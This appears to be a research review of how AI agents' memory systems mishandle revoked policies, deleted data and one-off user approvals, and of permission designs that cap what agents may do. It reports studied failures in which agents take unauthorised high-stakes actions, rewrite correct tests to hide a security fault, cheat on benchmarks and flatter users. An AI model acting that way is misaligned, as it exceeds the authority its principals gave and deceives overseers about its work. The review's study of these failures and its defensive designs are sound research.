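A revocation can fail because the memory system never marks the record as revoked, because it hides the mark from the application, or because the application can see the mark but nothing stops the record from reaching the agent. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, found all three failures in five memory systems that developers can add to an agent.

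The researchers gave each system an old policy and a new one that contradicted it. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a deployment, and the new policy ruled this out. In one set of tests, they wrote both policies directly into the store in the system's own format. In the other, they supplied ordinary text describing the change, and the system had to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

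| System | Policies written directly into the store | Change described in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returns the old policy, with a visible mark | Records the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0, default settings | Withholds the old policy | Records it in none |
| mem0, filter switched off | Returns the old policy, with a visible mark | Records it in none |
| langmem and cognee | Delete the old policy | Record it in none |
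| Zep | Does not allow this | Records it in 6 of 9, but hides the mark |

Zep runs on the same engine as Graphiti and marks revoked facts internally, but it does not include the marks in its results. The researchers found the marks only by looking inside the store, which an application cannot do. A developer who uses Zep therefore cannot filter out revoked facts, even if the system has identified them correctly.

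An agent can also fail to record that a rule it learned itself has stopped working. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, had agents experiment with business software and write down its hidden rules, for example that changing the quantity on an order line also changes the total. The researchers then changed one rule, added another and disabled a third. The agents, tested with three language models, revised the changed rule and learned the new one, but never retired the disabled one with any of the models.

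The agents learned by editing a record and looking for changes they had not made themselves. This works well for finding a new rule, but a rule that has stopped working produces no change to find. EvoBelief can more easily detect this, because a missing effect contradicts its prediction. Mishra and colleagues switched off only one rule, so their result doesn't show how often agents miss that a rule has stopped working.

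### How often agents acted on a revoked policy

Shen and colleagues measured the effect on agents' decisions in the two configurations that returned a revoked policy with a revocation mark visible to the application. These were Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its filter switched off. In each trial, a user asked an ordinary question, the system returned up to ten records, and the agent chose between a safe action and one that only the revoked policy allowed. The test ran nine models through nine scenarios ten times each in both configurations, for a total of 1,620 trials.

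Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials. An instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered this only to 37.2%. The agents received the text of both policies but not their dates or marks, so they had no reliable way to tell which policy was superseded.

A second defence checked the agent's chosen action and blocked it if it conflicted with current policy. This lowered the rate only to 18.1%, even though the researchers gave the checker the text of the revoked policies, which it would not normally have. When the software instead removed revoked records before the agent read anything, no agent took the unsafe action.

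The comparison within mem0 is a good test of the effect of filtering because the stored data and the models were the same. The agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials with the default filter on, but took 341 unsafe actions with it off.

The experiment did not test an agent that reads the old policy labeled "revoked". Such a label would probably help, but other evidence suggests it might not remove the policy's influence entirely. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave models a statement and then an explicit correction, such as a meeting moved from Thursday to Monday. In eight of nine models, reading the old value raised its odds relative to the correct one roughly two- to tenfold, compared with a control in which the old value belonged to a different event. The models may still have answered correctly.

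In six of the models, the effect persisted when the researchers blocked the answer from drawing directly on the old statement. It disappeared only when they also blocked all the text after the statement, including the correction, from drawing on the old value. The models had already carried that value into their processing of later text. Filtering out a record before the model reads it avoids this.

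### Why the revoked policy ranked first, and why stronger models did not help

In both configurations, the revoked policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario. A search by meaning can rank a policy highly even after it has been revoked. Shen and colleagues also think the search ranks absolute phrasing higher, and the old policies tended to be more absolute, as in "must be blocked" compared with "are monitored". They did not test this by rewording the policies. They also wrote the scenarios themselves, so the consistent ranking may partly reflect their choice of words.

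Newer or more expensive models were not reliably safer. Among the three flagship models, the unsafe rate ranged from 33.3% for GPT-5.5 to 58.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The cheaper models included both the lowest rate overall, 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast, and the highest, 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Better reasoning cannot recover a date that the software has left out. Instructing the models to disregard superseded facts made no difference to GLM-5.2, and Gemma-3-27B-IT took the unsafe action slightly more often when given that instruction.

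The type of decision mattered more than the model. Agents took the unsafe action 81.0% of the time in the four scenarios where their instructions did not forbid it, and 12.9% of the time in the five where their instructions did. Most of the unsafe actions in the second group came from a single scenario about deleting backups. Because the rates differ so much, the overall figure of 43.1% depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. The gap does not measure the effect of the prohibition alone, since the two groups also differed in other ways.

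The figure also comes from trials in which the researchers had written both policies directly into the stores. When Graphiti had to extract the policies from ordinary text, agents took the unsafe action in only 81 of 810 trials, or 10%. On Zep, which accepts only ordinary text, they did so in 364 of 810, or 45%.

None of the five systems in the paper enforced revocation in every case. The abstract makes the broader claim that no system enforces revocation by default, but mem0, with its default settings, withheld policies that already carried a mark, and langmem and cognee deleted the old policy when the researchers wrote the records directly.

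The records were also organisational policies rather than lessons the agents had learned. The same kind of search could return an outdated rule about builds, but an agent might trust its own prediction more or less than a company policy. Most of the old policies also granted permissions, and when a permission is withdrawn, the surrounding system should stop allowing the action, whatever the agent reads.

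### Checking validity when the agent reads

Many safeguards check where a record came from. That helps against records planted by an attacker, but a rule the team wrote and later retired would still pass. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a memory that an agent derived from a record on day 31. A newer record replaced the source on day 68, but nobody updated the memory. On day 79, the memory's link to its source was still correct, but its content was out of date. The software therefore has to check whether a record is still valid each time the agent reads it.

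Shen and colleagues built a guard that does this for any memory system. It sits between the store and the agent and first removes every record that the store has marked as revoked. It then compares the remaining records in pairs. Two records count as being about the same subject if they share enough of their words:

$$\text{overlap}(x, y) = \frac{|W(x) \cap W(y)|}{\min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)} \ge 0.45$$

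where $W(x)$ is the set of meaningful words in record $x$. The guard treats the pair as conflicting if the records also contain opposite terms, give different quantities or differ in their use of negation. It then withholds the older record and reports why. If it cannot tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

When the records had no dates, an earlier version of the guard guessed that the one higher in the search results was newer. But the results were ordered by relevance, and the revoked policy tended to come first. In one test without dates or marks, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. Guessing was worse than doing nothing because it withheld the only record that could have corrected the agent.

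Even dates can mislead an agent about which rule is current, because if it copies an old rule into a new summary, the summary has a later date than the rule's replacement. It is safer to link each old rule to its replacement when the change happens, as the memory described in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) does.

Where the store exposed its revocation marks, the guard matched the ordinary filter, with no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials, as expected since both read the same marks. Ordinary text was a harder test because many revocations had no mark. With mem0, the guard prevented every unsafe action, while the filter let through 5 in 810 trials with default settings and 24 with the other configuration. On Zep, the guard lowered the number of unsafe actions from 364 to 315. Agents did slightly worse with the guard than with no defence on cognee (53 unsafe actions compared with 44) and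 Graphiti (83 compared with 81).

In these tests the guard also withheld 22 of the 132 current facts that the systems returned. This could happen in the documentation project if its store contained the rule "documentation changes pass the build" and a later note that "documentation changes with dead links do not pass the build". The note is an exception to the rule, and both can be useful. But the guard would withhold the older, general rule because the two share most of their words and differ in negation.

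Simple filtering can still help a great deal. *StaleBench* (2026) tested two releases of a memory system. One release gave the model both a current and a superseded value 94.7% of the time. A wrapper that used no language model improved results by 18.0 points for one release and 36.7 for the other.

### What the agent wrote while it still believed the rule

A filter removes revoked records but not what the agent wrote because of them. Suppose the agent skips a trial build because of a rule that the team later revokes, and notes, "Deployed the tutorial without a trial build, following normal practice." The revocation marks the rule but not the note, so the next agent can read the note and skip the trial build too.

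Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti. Whenever an agent took the unsafe action, they added its decision to the store and gave three later agents related tasks, one after another. Decisions saved as explicit records always stayed in the store as current. Even with the filter on, the later agents took the unsafe action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs. Without such a record, the same filter had prevented every unsafe action.

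Ordinary use was less harmful because Graphiti's normal process for adding information kept only 43 of the 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. The filtered rate for the later agents was between 7.5% and 12.8%. But the next agent took the unsafe action in 19 of the 22 runs where the decision remained current. The danger therefore depends greatly on whether an application deliberately records its agents' decisions, as many would for auditing.

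A second agent that reads the same store may not catch the mistake either. In another test, a reviewing agent answered its own question about what the policy required, without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of cases. Without the first agent's note in the store, the figure was still 81.7%, because the reviewer's search also returned the revoked policy. Filtering what every agent read removed the problem in this test, but filtering only what the first agent read would have left the reviewer exposed to the revoked policy.

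In another test, agents used simulated tools instead of choosing an action from a list. They used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of 360 runs, and filtering lowered this to 2.2%. A safeguard that refused known dangerous shell commands left the rate at 17.2%, because most of the harmful actions were not on its list. It did not check whether a principal had authorised each action.

### Copies and summaries

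Agents produce a lot of derived text even when they do not record their decisions. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Agents can then use those memories to write others. The paper also reports that mem0 2.2.1 copies a deleted memory's text into its history table.

Deleting only the original record may achieve almost nothing. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that removing the original had no detectable effect on what a surviving summary revealed. Rewriting the summary from the remaining records, deleting it, or replacing it with a marker all stopped the leak. Ding and colleagues' survey found that few systems extend a deletion to derived copies. Many only lower an old record's rank, so a search that matches it closely enough can still retrieve it.

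In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a message containing an invented secret code, had software copy the message into a summary, and then deleted the original. One direct question recovered the code in 68% of cases in one set and 64% in another, compared with none where the agent had never received the code. This is not surprising, because the summary repeated the message word for word. But in a second experiment, only separate parts of the code remained, and three models still put it back together in 62% to 99% of cases.

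A learned rule can still affect what an agent does after a reviewer deletes it, if the agent's other notes imply the same rule. For example, a reviewer may delete "skip the trial build for documentation changes", but the agent could still have notes that trial builds are for risky changes and that documentation changes are not risky. Searching for the deleted sentence would not find either note.

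Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tested behaviour as well as wording. After they removed a revoked preference from its source, the agent never repeated the original text but still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes, because its own summary had paraphrased it. Their remedy is to restore the agent's state from just before the information arrived and rerun everything after that point without it. If the information arrived at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, this takes

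$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps. Removing a rule that arrived at step 91 of 100 means rerunning ten steps, but a rule from several months ago could affect most of the agent's work. The method also assumes that the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime. Rerunning the session cannot undo a deployment that customers have already used.

An agent can save work by following recorded dependencies, as truth maintenance systems did, and reviewing only what depended on the revoked rule. *Stashbird* (2026) keeps facts that another episode still supports, removes those with no remaining support, and withholds affected summaries until it has rewritten them.

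In the *AfterDeleteBench* tests, no code was recoverable after the software removed or rebuilt every summary that had used the deleted message. But the benchmark had a complete record of which summaries had used which messages. In *PACMI*, Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between memories by hand. Wrong answers fell from 11 to 3 in 300 when those links were followed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Neither study shows that an agent can reliably identify such links from its own notes.

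### Deletion in shared memory

Revocation becomes harder when many people use the same memory. *GATEMEM* (2026) simulates assistants in hospitals, offices, schools and households, where different people add facts, correct them and ask the assistant to forget them. Of its 2,218 test questions, 763 are attempts to recover information that a user has asked the assistant to delete. The assistant passes only if it reports that it has no such memory, without revealing or confirming the deleted information.

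The table combines the results from all four settings. The last column gives the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answered correctly.

| What the model can read | Deletion failures, GPT-5.4 | Deletion failures, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Legitimate questions answered, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 6.4% | 48.9% | 85.0% |
| Past messages found by search | 14.9% | 62.6% | 55.4% |
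| Past messages found by search, with access rules | 10.0% | 42.5% | 42.2% |
| Memories stored by mem0 | 11.3% | 40.2% | 32.7% |

GPT-5.4 failed least often when it had the full history, even though that history contained the deleted information. This is probably because the history also contained the deletion request, whereas a search can return the original fact without the later request. That may explain why GPT-5.4 did much better here than the strongest models did in the revocation study, where nothing in the text showed which policy was out of date. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the weaker model, still failed almost half the time with the same history.

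The lower failure rates for mem0 with Gemini are less reassuring than they look, because a system that remembers little can reveal less, and mem0 answered only about a third of legitimate questions with GPT-5.4. *GATEMEM* also tests only what the assistant tells people, so a system can pass even if the deleted record remains in its store.

Yes-or-no questions were among the questions that most easily caused failures. In one case, a user asked whether a deleted instruction had been to ask for a particular house manager after 6 p.m. An assistant could reveal the instruction just by answering yes, and a filter that only checks the reply for the deleted wording would miss this.

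## How can a learned rule come to act as a permission nobody gave?

When the developer said "go ahead, no need to check with me", the approval covered only one correction to an installation guide. There is no wider permission to revoke, but the agent may behave as though it had one. It may record a broader permission than the developer gave, or read too much into an accurate note. It may repeat whatever earned good ratings in the past. Or its software may apply an old approval to new tasks.

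### Writing down more than the user said

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless chores, then tested how the notes the agents wrote about those chores affected riskier work. The 20 chores included deleting a to-do file, closing a draft code change and revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user dismissed the question with one of six replies, including the developer's from the running example. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note in its memory file. Pairing each chore with each reply gave 120 sessions per model. The researchers tested five Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

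After one deletion, Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)." The user had waived confirmation only once, for one set of files. The note records the waiver without the situation it applied to, which is how a rule becomes entrenched in Schauer's sense.

Liang and colleagues describe this error with sets of situations. Let $H$ be the original session and $m$ the memory that came out of it. Then $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ contains the situations in which the user's instruction really applies, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ those that the wording of the memory covers. The agent has written too broad a note if

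$$\operatorname{sc}(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

that is, if the note covers at least one situation that the instruction did not. The remembered action can still be right where the agent learned it. An agent that notes "deploy without asking" and follows the note to the letter does no harm on the installation guide. It goes wrong on every later deployment where it should have asked.

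A language model rated the scope of 599 notes by the Claude models, and of the instructions behind them, on a scale from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission, including for irreversible actions that affect other people). It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instructions behind them. The median rating was 1 for the instructions and 3 for the notes. Depending on the Claude model, between 69% and 94% of notes stated a standing rule for future sessions, compared with 15% of GPT-5.6's notes.

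The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with 200 simulated high-stakes tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life. In each task, a user requested an action, and the agent could find a reason to check with the user first by looking at the surroundings. The agents had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check when warranted. In one task, the user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent raised the problem in all ten attempts without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten with the note about deletions.

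The table shows how often the Claude models acted without the necessary check, averaged over the two halves of the test. The middle column is for agents that read the full transcript of the original session instead of a note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
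| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.6 also took more unsafe actions with its notes than without them. The notes all came from coding chores, but they did about as much harm outside coding. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 81% of the coding episodes and 79% of the everyday ones. In one everyday episode, it cancelled a care visit at which a woman was due to receive eye drops for glaucoma, even though the son who would be there instead hadn't been trained to give them.

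These figures do not estimate how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the tasks to provoke them and every task lay outside the scope of the original instruction. The software also loaded the one relevant note automatically, whereas a working agent may have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few.

### Reading an accurate record too broadly

Suppose the agent writes in its notes, "On 3 March the developer let me deploy a correction to the installation guide without asking." The note is accurate and covers only that one deployment. But in April, before deploying a new page on deleting customer accounts, the agent could read the note and conclude that this developer doesn't like questions.

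The transcripts test for this error. A transcript contains exactly what the user said and about which chore, so its scope matches the original session. If an agent takes liberties only after reading a transcript, it must have drawn the broader conclusion while reading. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in a third of episodes after reading a transcript and in almost none without one. Opus 4.8 did as badly with transcripts as with notes, so better note-taking alone would not have protected it.

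Some tasks made this error much more likely. In 47 of the 200, the user handed the agent a batch of decisions already marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. For example, a batch of disability assessments marked a blind man's status as unconfirmed because he had not answered a request for evidence sent in a format he could not read. On these batches, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note. On the other 153 tasks, notes were at least four times as harmful as transcripts for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Liang and colleagues do not know why batches differ. The word "reviewed" may already suggest approval, and the agent may then lose any remaining doubt when it reads the transcript. A developer who hands over twelve approved documentation edits, one of which deletes a warning about data loss, would be relying on the agent to question that approval.

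The gap between the last two columns of the table roughly indicates how much harm came from writing notes too broadly. But a two-line note also stands out more than a long transcript and reads more like an instruction, so a short note that kept the original limit would be a fairer comparison. The closest match in the study is the set of notes that the judge rated at level 2 or below, which still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for notes at level 4. Liang and colleagues conclude that even narrow notes carry over to new tasks. However, level 2 is still above the median for the instructions, so many of these notes may also have been somewhat too broad. The figures show that a reviewer cannot tell which notes are safe just by reading them.

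### The same mistake with other rules

Agents also applied rules too broadly when the rules had nothing to do with permission. In another experiment, they repaired up to 15 outdated tests. Each time, the code was correct and locked, and the test still expected the code's old behaviour, so changing the test was the right repair. Agents often recorded this as a procedure. The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 cases, where the test was correct and the locked code contained a faulty safeguard. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault.

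After ten repairs, Sonnet 5's notes raised the rate at which it hid the fault from 3.2% without memory to 82.3%. The rate rose from 12.0% to 76.8% for Opus 4.7 and from 36% to 96% for GPT-5.6. One fault gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. The five Claude models hid it in 33 of 60 attempts with notes and in none of 15 without. They mostly did so by rewriting the test to expect the wrong result, so the test would fail for anyone who later fixed the code.

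Most of the harm here came from the writing, since Sonnet 5 hid the fault in only 0.8% of cases when it had transcripts of the same repairs. An agent on the documentation project could make the same mistake if, after several pages had moved, it noted "when a link test fails, update the test". It would then change a correct test that had caught a missing page.

The notes also increased outright cheating. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating, Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without its notes and 74% with them. The rate rose partly because the notes changed how many runs finished within the limit. Among finished runs, it rose from 60% to 95%. Fable 5's cheating rate over all runs barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

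Notes about feedback distorted the agents' judgement. When Sonnet 4.6 had notes from sessions where users asked for kindness after a painful event, it preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time if the user had supposedly written it, up from 21%. Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, when it had notes from sessions where users complained that earlier feedback had let their errors through.

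Liang and colleagues suggest three remedies that they did not test. Developers could train models to record the task, the occasion and who gave the permission. The surrounding software could ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. Models could also learn to treat preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high. In one variation, Sonnet 4.6's memory file already held a long, unrelated description of the user. The model happened to write fewer standing rules, and unsafe actions fell from 80.1% to 52.8%. The rules it did write were as harmful as before, and three other Claude models showed no consistent improvement.

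### Repeating what earned high ratings

Suppose the developer rates the agent's work after each task, giving five stars when it deploys at once and three when it stops to ask. The agent may correctly learn that deploying at once earns better ratings. The ratings show what the developer liked about finished work, but they do not authorise the next deployment.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that consult records of past actions and the ratings they received. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of rated actions and a new request. In one, a customer-service agent had received high ratings for giving refunds and began offering them to customers who had not asked. In another, patients had responded well to reassurance and breathing exercises, so the agent recommended them to someone who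 had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the well-rated action against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so.

A single event may be enough to start this. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the next measurement, its answers to the ten test questions had become much less safe. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to that refund, based on the agent's logs. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one simulation, and repeated runs with and without the refund would be better evidence.

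Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran a similar test of 40 cases on 11 newer models. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the models. In the last column, the prompt also contained a safety warning.

| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48.2% | 80.9% | 53.6% |
| Customer service | 0.9% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
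| Medicine | 0.0% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| Finance | 0.9% | 31.8% | 23.6% |

In sales, ten of the models often responded unsafely even without memory, so memory explains only part of that result. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe response in any field, with or without memory. The effect is therefore not inevitable, though the experiment does not show why this model was unaffected. The warning lowered GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but left its rate in customer service at 100%. Two other models did slightly worse in sales with the warning, but that could be chance because each field had only about ten cases.

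Memory also made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and summarise its strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of 160 requests to write malicious programs before it had these strategies, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases after it had the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

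Telling the agent that its memories were "references" rather than "rules" helped somewhat. Refusals rose to 66.9%, and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. In the cases with rated histories, the same instruction lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect with seven models that had collected experience only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When agents kept learning as they worked, retrieving more past experiences for each task also made them less safe, even though each experience was harmless.

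Storing refusals as well as successes prevented much of this. But GPT-4o then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of needless refusals. If the documentation agent stored one refused deployment, it might likewise learn to refuse routine corrections.

### Approvals that outlive their task

The software around an agent can also extend a permission. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals given for one task can remain active in later tasks and sessions, after the circumstances that justified them have passed.

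Suppose the developer clicks "always allow" so that the agent can publish the installation guide, and the software saves an approval for the deploy command. A month later, the agent is working on the payment page, which is deployed with the same command. The permission check finds the saved approval and allows the deployment. The check works as designed, but the effect ceiling is now higher than the developer intended.

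A saved approval of this kind removes the prompt that would otherwise stop an agent with an overbroad note. Deleting the note does not restore the prompt, and the agent could still reason its way to using the approval without the note, so the developer has to withdraw the approval separately.

### Permission, habit or weakened caution?

An agent that skips asking a question after reading "no need to check with me" appears to be relying on a permission. It might instead be copying an earlier action, or the extra text might have distracted it from the risk. The experiments differ in how well they separate these explanations.

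The tests with waived confirmations come closest to showing a rule treated as a permission, because the notes record what a user allowed. Even there, the agents seem to have learned to hurry rather than to treat the rule as a permission. In a further 100 tasks, no user was available, and the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. In one, the check would have shown that a clean-up was about to delete eleven years of correspondence under a legal preservation order. A user who doesn't want to answer questions has not asked the agent to stop checking its own work. Yet with notes from the same chores, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check and acted at least 66% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so at least 35% of the time.

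Liang and colleagues also replaced the waiver with a request for speed, "you should prioritize speed here". On the tasks where the agent should have asked the user, the resulting notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to 51% and 57% in the two halves of the test, compared with 79% and 81% for the notes about confirmation. The waiver may have added more than this difference of 24 to 28 points, because some of the notes about speed also contained a permission. In one, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "prefers fast execution over extra confirmation steps", which the user had not said.

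The refund cases are harder to interpret. Giving away a company's money requires permission, and the agent had only ratings to guide it. But it may have copied the refunds without any view on whether it was entitled to make them. In the gunshot case, the agent gave terrible advice that had suited earlier patients, so permission was not the issue. The faulty tests are another case of a procedure applied in the wrong place.

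The results on harmful requests are evidence of weakened refusal. Strategies for fixing bugs do not include permission to write malware, and no developer's approval would make writing it acceptable. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which added experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most to experience that taught the agent how to carry out actions but not when to refrain. In the household tests, however, between 18% and 39% of these cases occurred because the agent had previously looked safe only by failing to produce its answer in the required format, which it then learned from the stored examples.

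To rule out the possibility that the added text was just distracting the agent, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with an equally long expansion of the agent's instructions. Attack success stayed close to its original level. With GPT-4o on the browser tasks, attacks succeeded 38% of the time with the longer instructions and 51% with experience. This is good evidence that length alone did not cause the harm. But the longer instructions included extra clarifications and constraints, which may have made the agent more careful. Experience from an unrelated kind of task would have been a more neutral replacement.

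The accidental improvement in Sonnet 4.6 is also evidence against distraction as the main explanation for its unsafe actions. If any extra text made the agent careless, a long description of the user should have made its actions less safe.

A better experiment would keep the risky task the same and change one thing in the note at a time. On the documentation project, the agent could face a deployment that plainly calls for a question, after reading one of these notes:

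| What the note contains | What more unasked deployments than with no memory would suggest |
|---|---|
| The developer said not to ask before deploying | Any of the explanations |
| The agent deployed the guide at once and the build passed | The agent copies past actions |
| Facts of the same length about date formats | Extra text distracts the agent |
| The developer waived the question for the installation guide only | The agent reads a limited permission too broadly |
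| A visitor with no say over deployments said not to ask | The agent does not check who gave the permission |

If the agent treats the rule as a permission, the developer's general waiver should have a much larger effect than the record of a past deployment, and the visitor's remark should have almost none. If all three have the same effect, the agent is not treating the rule as a permission. The researchers could also put the developer's waiver before a request to write malware. If the agent refused less often there too, the waiver would have weakened its caution in general.

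The cause of an unauthorised deployment matters for choosing a remedy, even though the damage to the developer is the same whatever the cause. Recording who gave a permission, and for what, helps an agent that looks for permission but does little for one that copies whatever worked last time.

### The case for asking less often

Many users would object to an agent that treated every approval as covering only one action. Liang and colleagues start from the view that a useful assistant should not need the same instruction in every conversation, and they include a user's wish not to confirm routine operations among the things it should remember. A developer who has approved thirty spelling corrections and told the agent to stop asking could reasonably complain if it asks about the thirty-first. Constant questions can also make approval less meaningful, because people who have to approve everything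 may stop reading what they approve.

The agents in the study had some reason to generalize. One of the scripted replies was "you don't need to keep asking me", which sounds like a standing preference. The agents' instructions also told them to keep a note about the user that would help in future sessions, and a note that the user once let the agent delete a particular file would be of little help later. The agents may therefore have written some of the broad notes because they thought their instructions required it.

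The study also measured only one side of the trade-off, because every test task called for a check. It didn't measure how many unnecessary questions the same notes would have prevented on ordinary tasks. An agent that always asked would have scored perfectly, even though its users would probably have switched it off.

Even so, it is hard to read the scripted replies as permission for what the agents did. A second language model might disagree with the first about whether "you don't need to keep asking me" extends to the next clean-up, but nobody would extend it to a $1.2 million payment. The judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and the stakes of the test tasks at 9. An agent could have inferred that the user dislikes questions about trivial matters, handled the next to-do file without asking, and still asked about the payment.

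An agent that infers that a developer dislikes interruptions can also keep its questions brief and combine several into one, while still asking every necessary question. If it then asks for standing permission to deploy documentation corrections, it can save the developer's answer along with any limits the developer sets.

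## Can an agent keep learning while its permissions stay fixed?

A note about the limits of a permission protects the developer only if the agent writes it accurately and follows it, and agents often fail at both. Several designs from 2026 therefore keep the limits outside the agent's memory. The agent can keep learning and proposing actions based on its rules, while a permission check that it cannot edit determines which actions it may carry out.

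*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three things that can grow as an agent develops. Competence is what the agent can work out or plan, affordance is what its tools let it attempt, and authority is what the surrounding system lets it do on the user's behalf. An agent on the documentation project may learn to write deployment commands, and a developer may install a tool that runs them, but neither change gives the agent permission to deploy.

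Ding and colleagues list five properties that an agent with lasting memory should preserve. One of them, authority monotonicity, holds that an agent's authority may only narrow. An agent that resets after every task satisfies all five properties trivially, because it keeps nothing that could authorise a later action. For an agent that works for months, the principle is too strict if nobody can make exceptions, because the agent could lose permissions but never regain them. Zhang and Zhang's design lets permissions shrink and grow, but only within a limit that the user has set.

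### Permissions that move beneath a fixed ceiling

In this design, a user's grant fixes three things at the start. The effect ceiling $B$ contains every effect that the grant can ever allow. The initial active authority $P_0$ is the part of the ceiling that the agent can use immediately. Authority here means execution authority, whereas EvoBelief uses the word for influence on predictions. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change to the agent or its circumstances after which the grant can remain valid.

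Suppose the developer issues this grant:

$$B = \{\text{edit}, \text{build}, \text{preview}\}, \qquad P_0 = \{\text{edit}, \text{build}\}$$

Here "edit" means changing documentation pages, "build" means running the build, and "preview" means publishing to a test site that only the team can see. Deployment to the live site is not in $B$, so the agent needs separate approval for each deployment.

As the work goes on, the software that runs the agent can propose a new active set, $P_t^{\text{prop}}$. It may always drop a permission. To add one, it needs evidence of a kind that the grant specified, such as ten passing builds. It also needs evidence to exchange one permission for another, because the new set contains something that the old one lacked. The permission check, which Zhang and Zhang call the monitor, then removes anything outside the ceiling:

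$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The events in this table are invented.

| What happens | Proposed set | Active set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer issues the grant | None yet | edit, build |
| Ten documentation builds pass | edit, build, preview | edit, build, preview |
| The agent completes forty safe deployments, each with the developer's separate approval | edit, build, preview, deploy | edit, build, preview |
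| The agent no longer needs the test site | edit, build | edit, build |
| The team switches the agent to another company's model, which the envelope does not allow | edit, build | None, until the developer issues a new grant |

The forty safe deployments are good evidence that the agent deploys documentation competently, and they may satisfy every evidence condition in the grant. But evidence can only affect the proposed set, and the intersection of that set with $B$ cannot contain anything that $B$ lacks:

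$$\text{deploy} \notin B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{deploy} \notin P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B \quad \text{for every } P_t^{\text{prop}}$$

Four hundred safe deployments would make no difference, because only a new grant from someone entitled to decide can enlarge the ceiling.

The last row of the table shows the separate test for change. Everything the agent proposes is still inside the ceiling, but the developer gave the grant to an agent that ran on a different model. The monitor lists the changes since the grant began and, if any of them falls outside the envelope, suspends the whole grant before the next protected action.

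A grant of permission can become out of date even if the agent itself doesn't change. When an agent moves from testing a page to publishing it, it may keep the same model, memory and tools, but its mistakes now have different consequences. Zhang and Zhang say a grant can also become out of date when a helper agent is added, the sandbox is weakened, or a web page enters the agent's memory.

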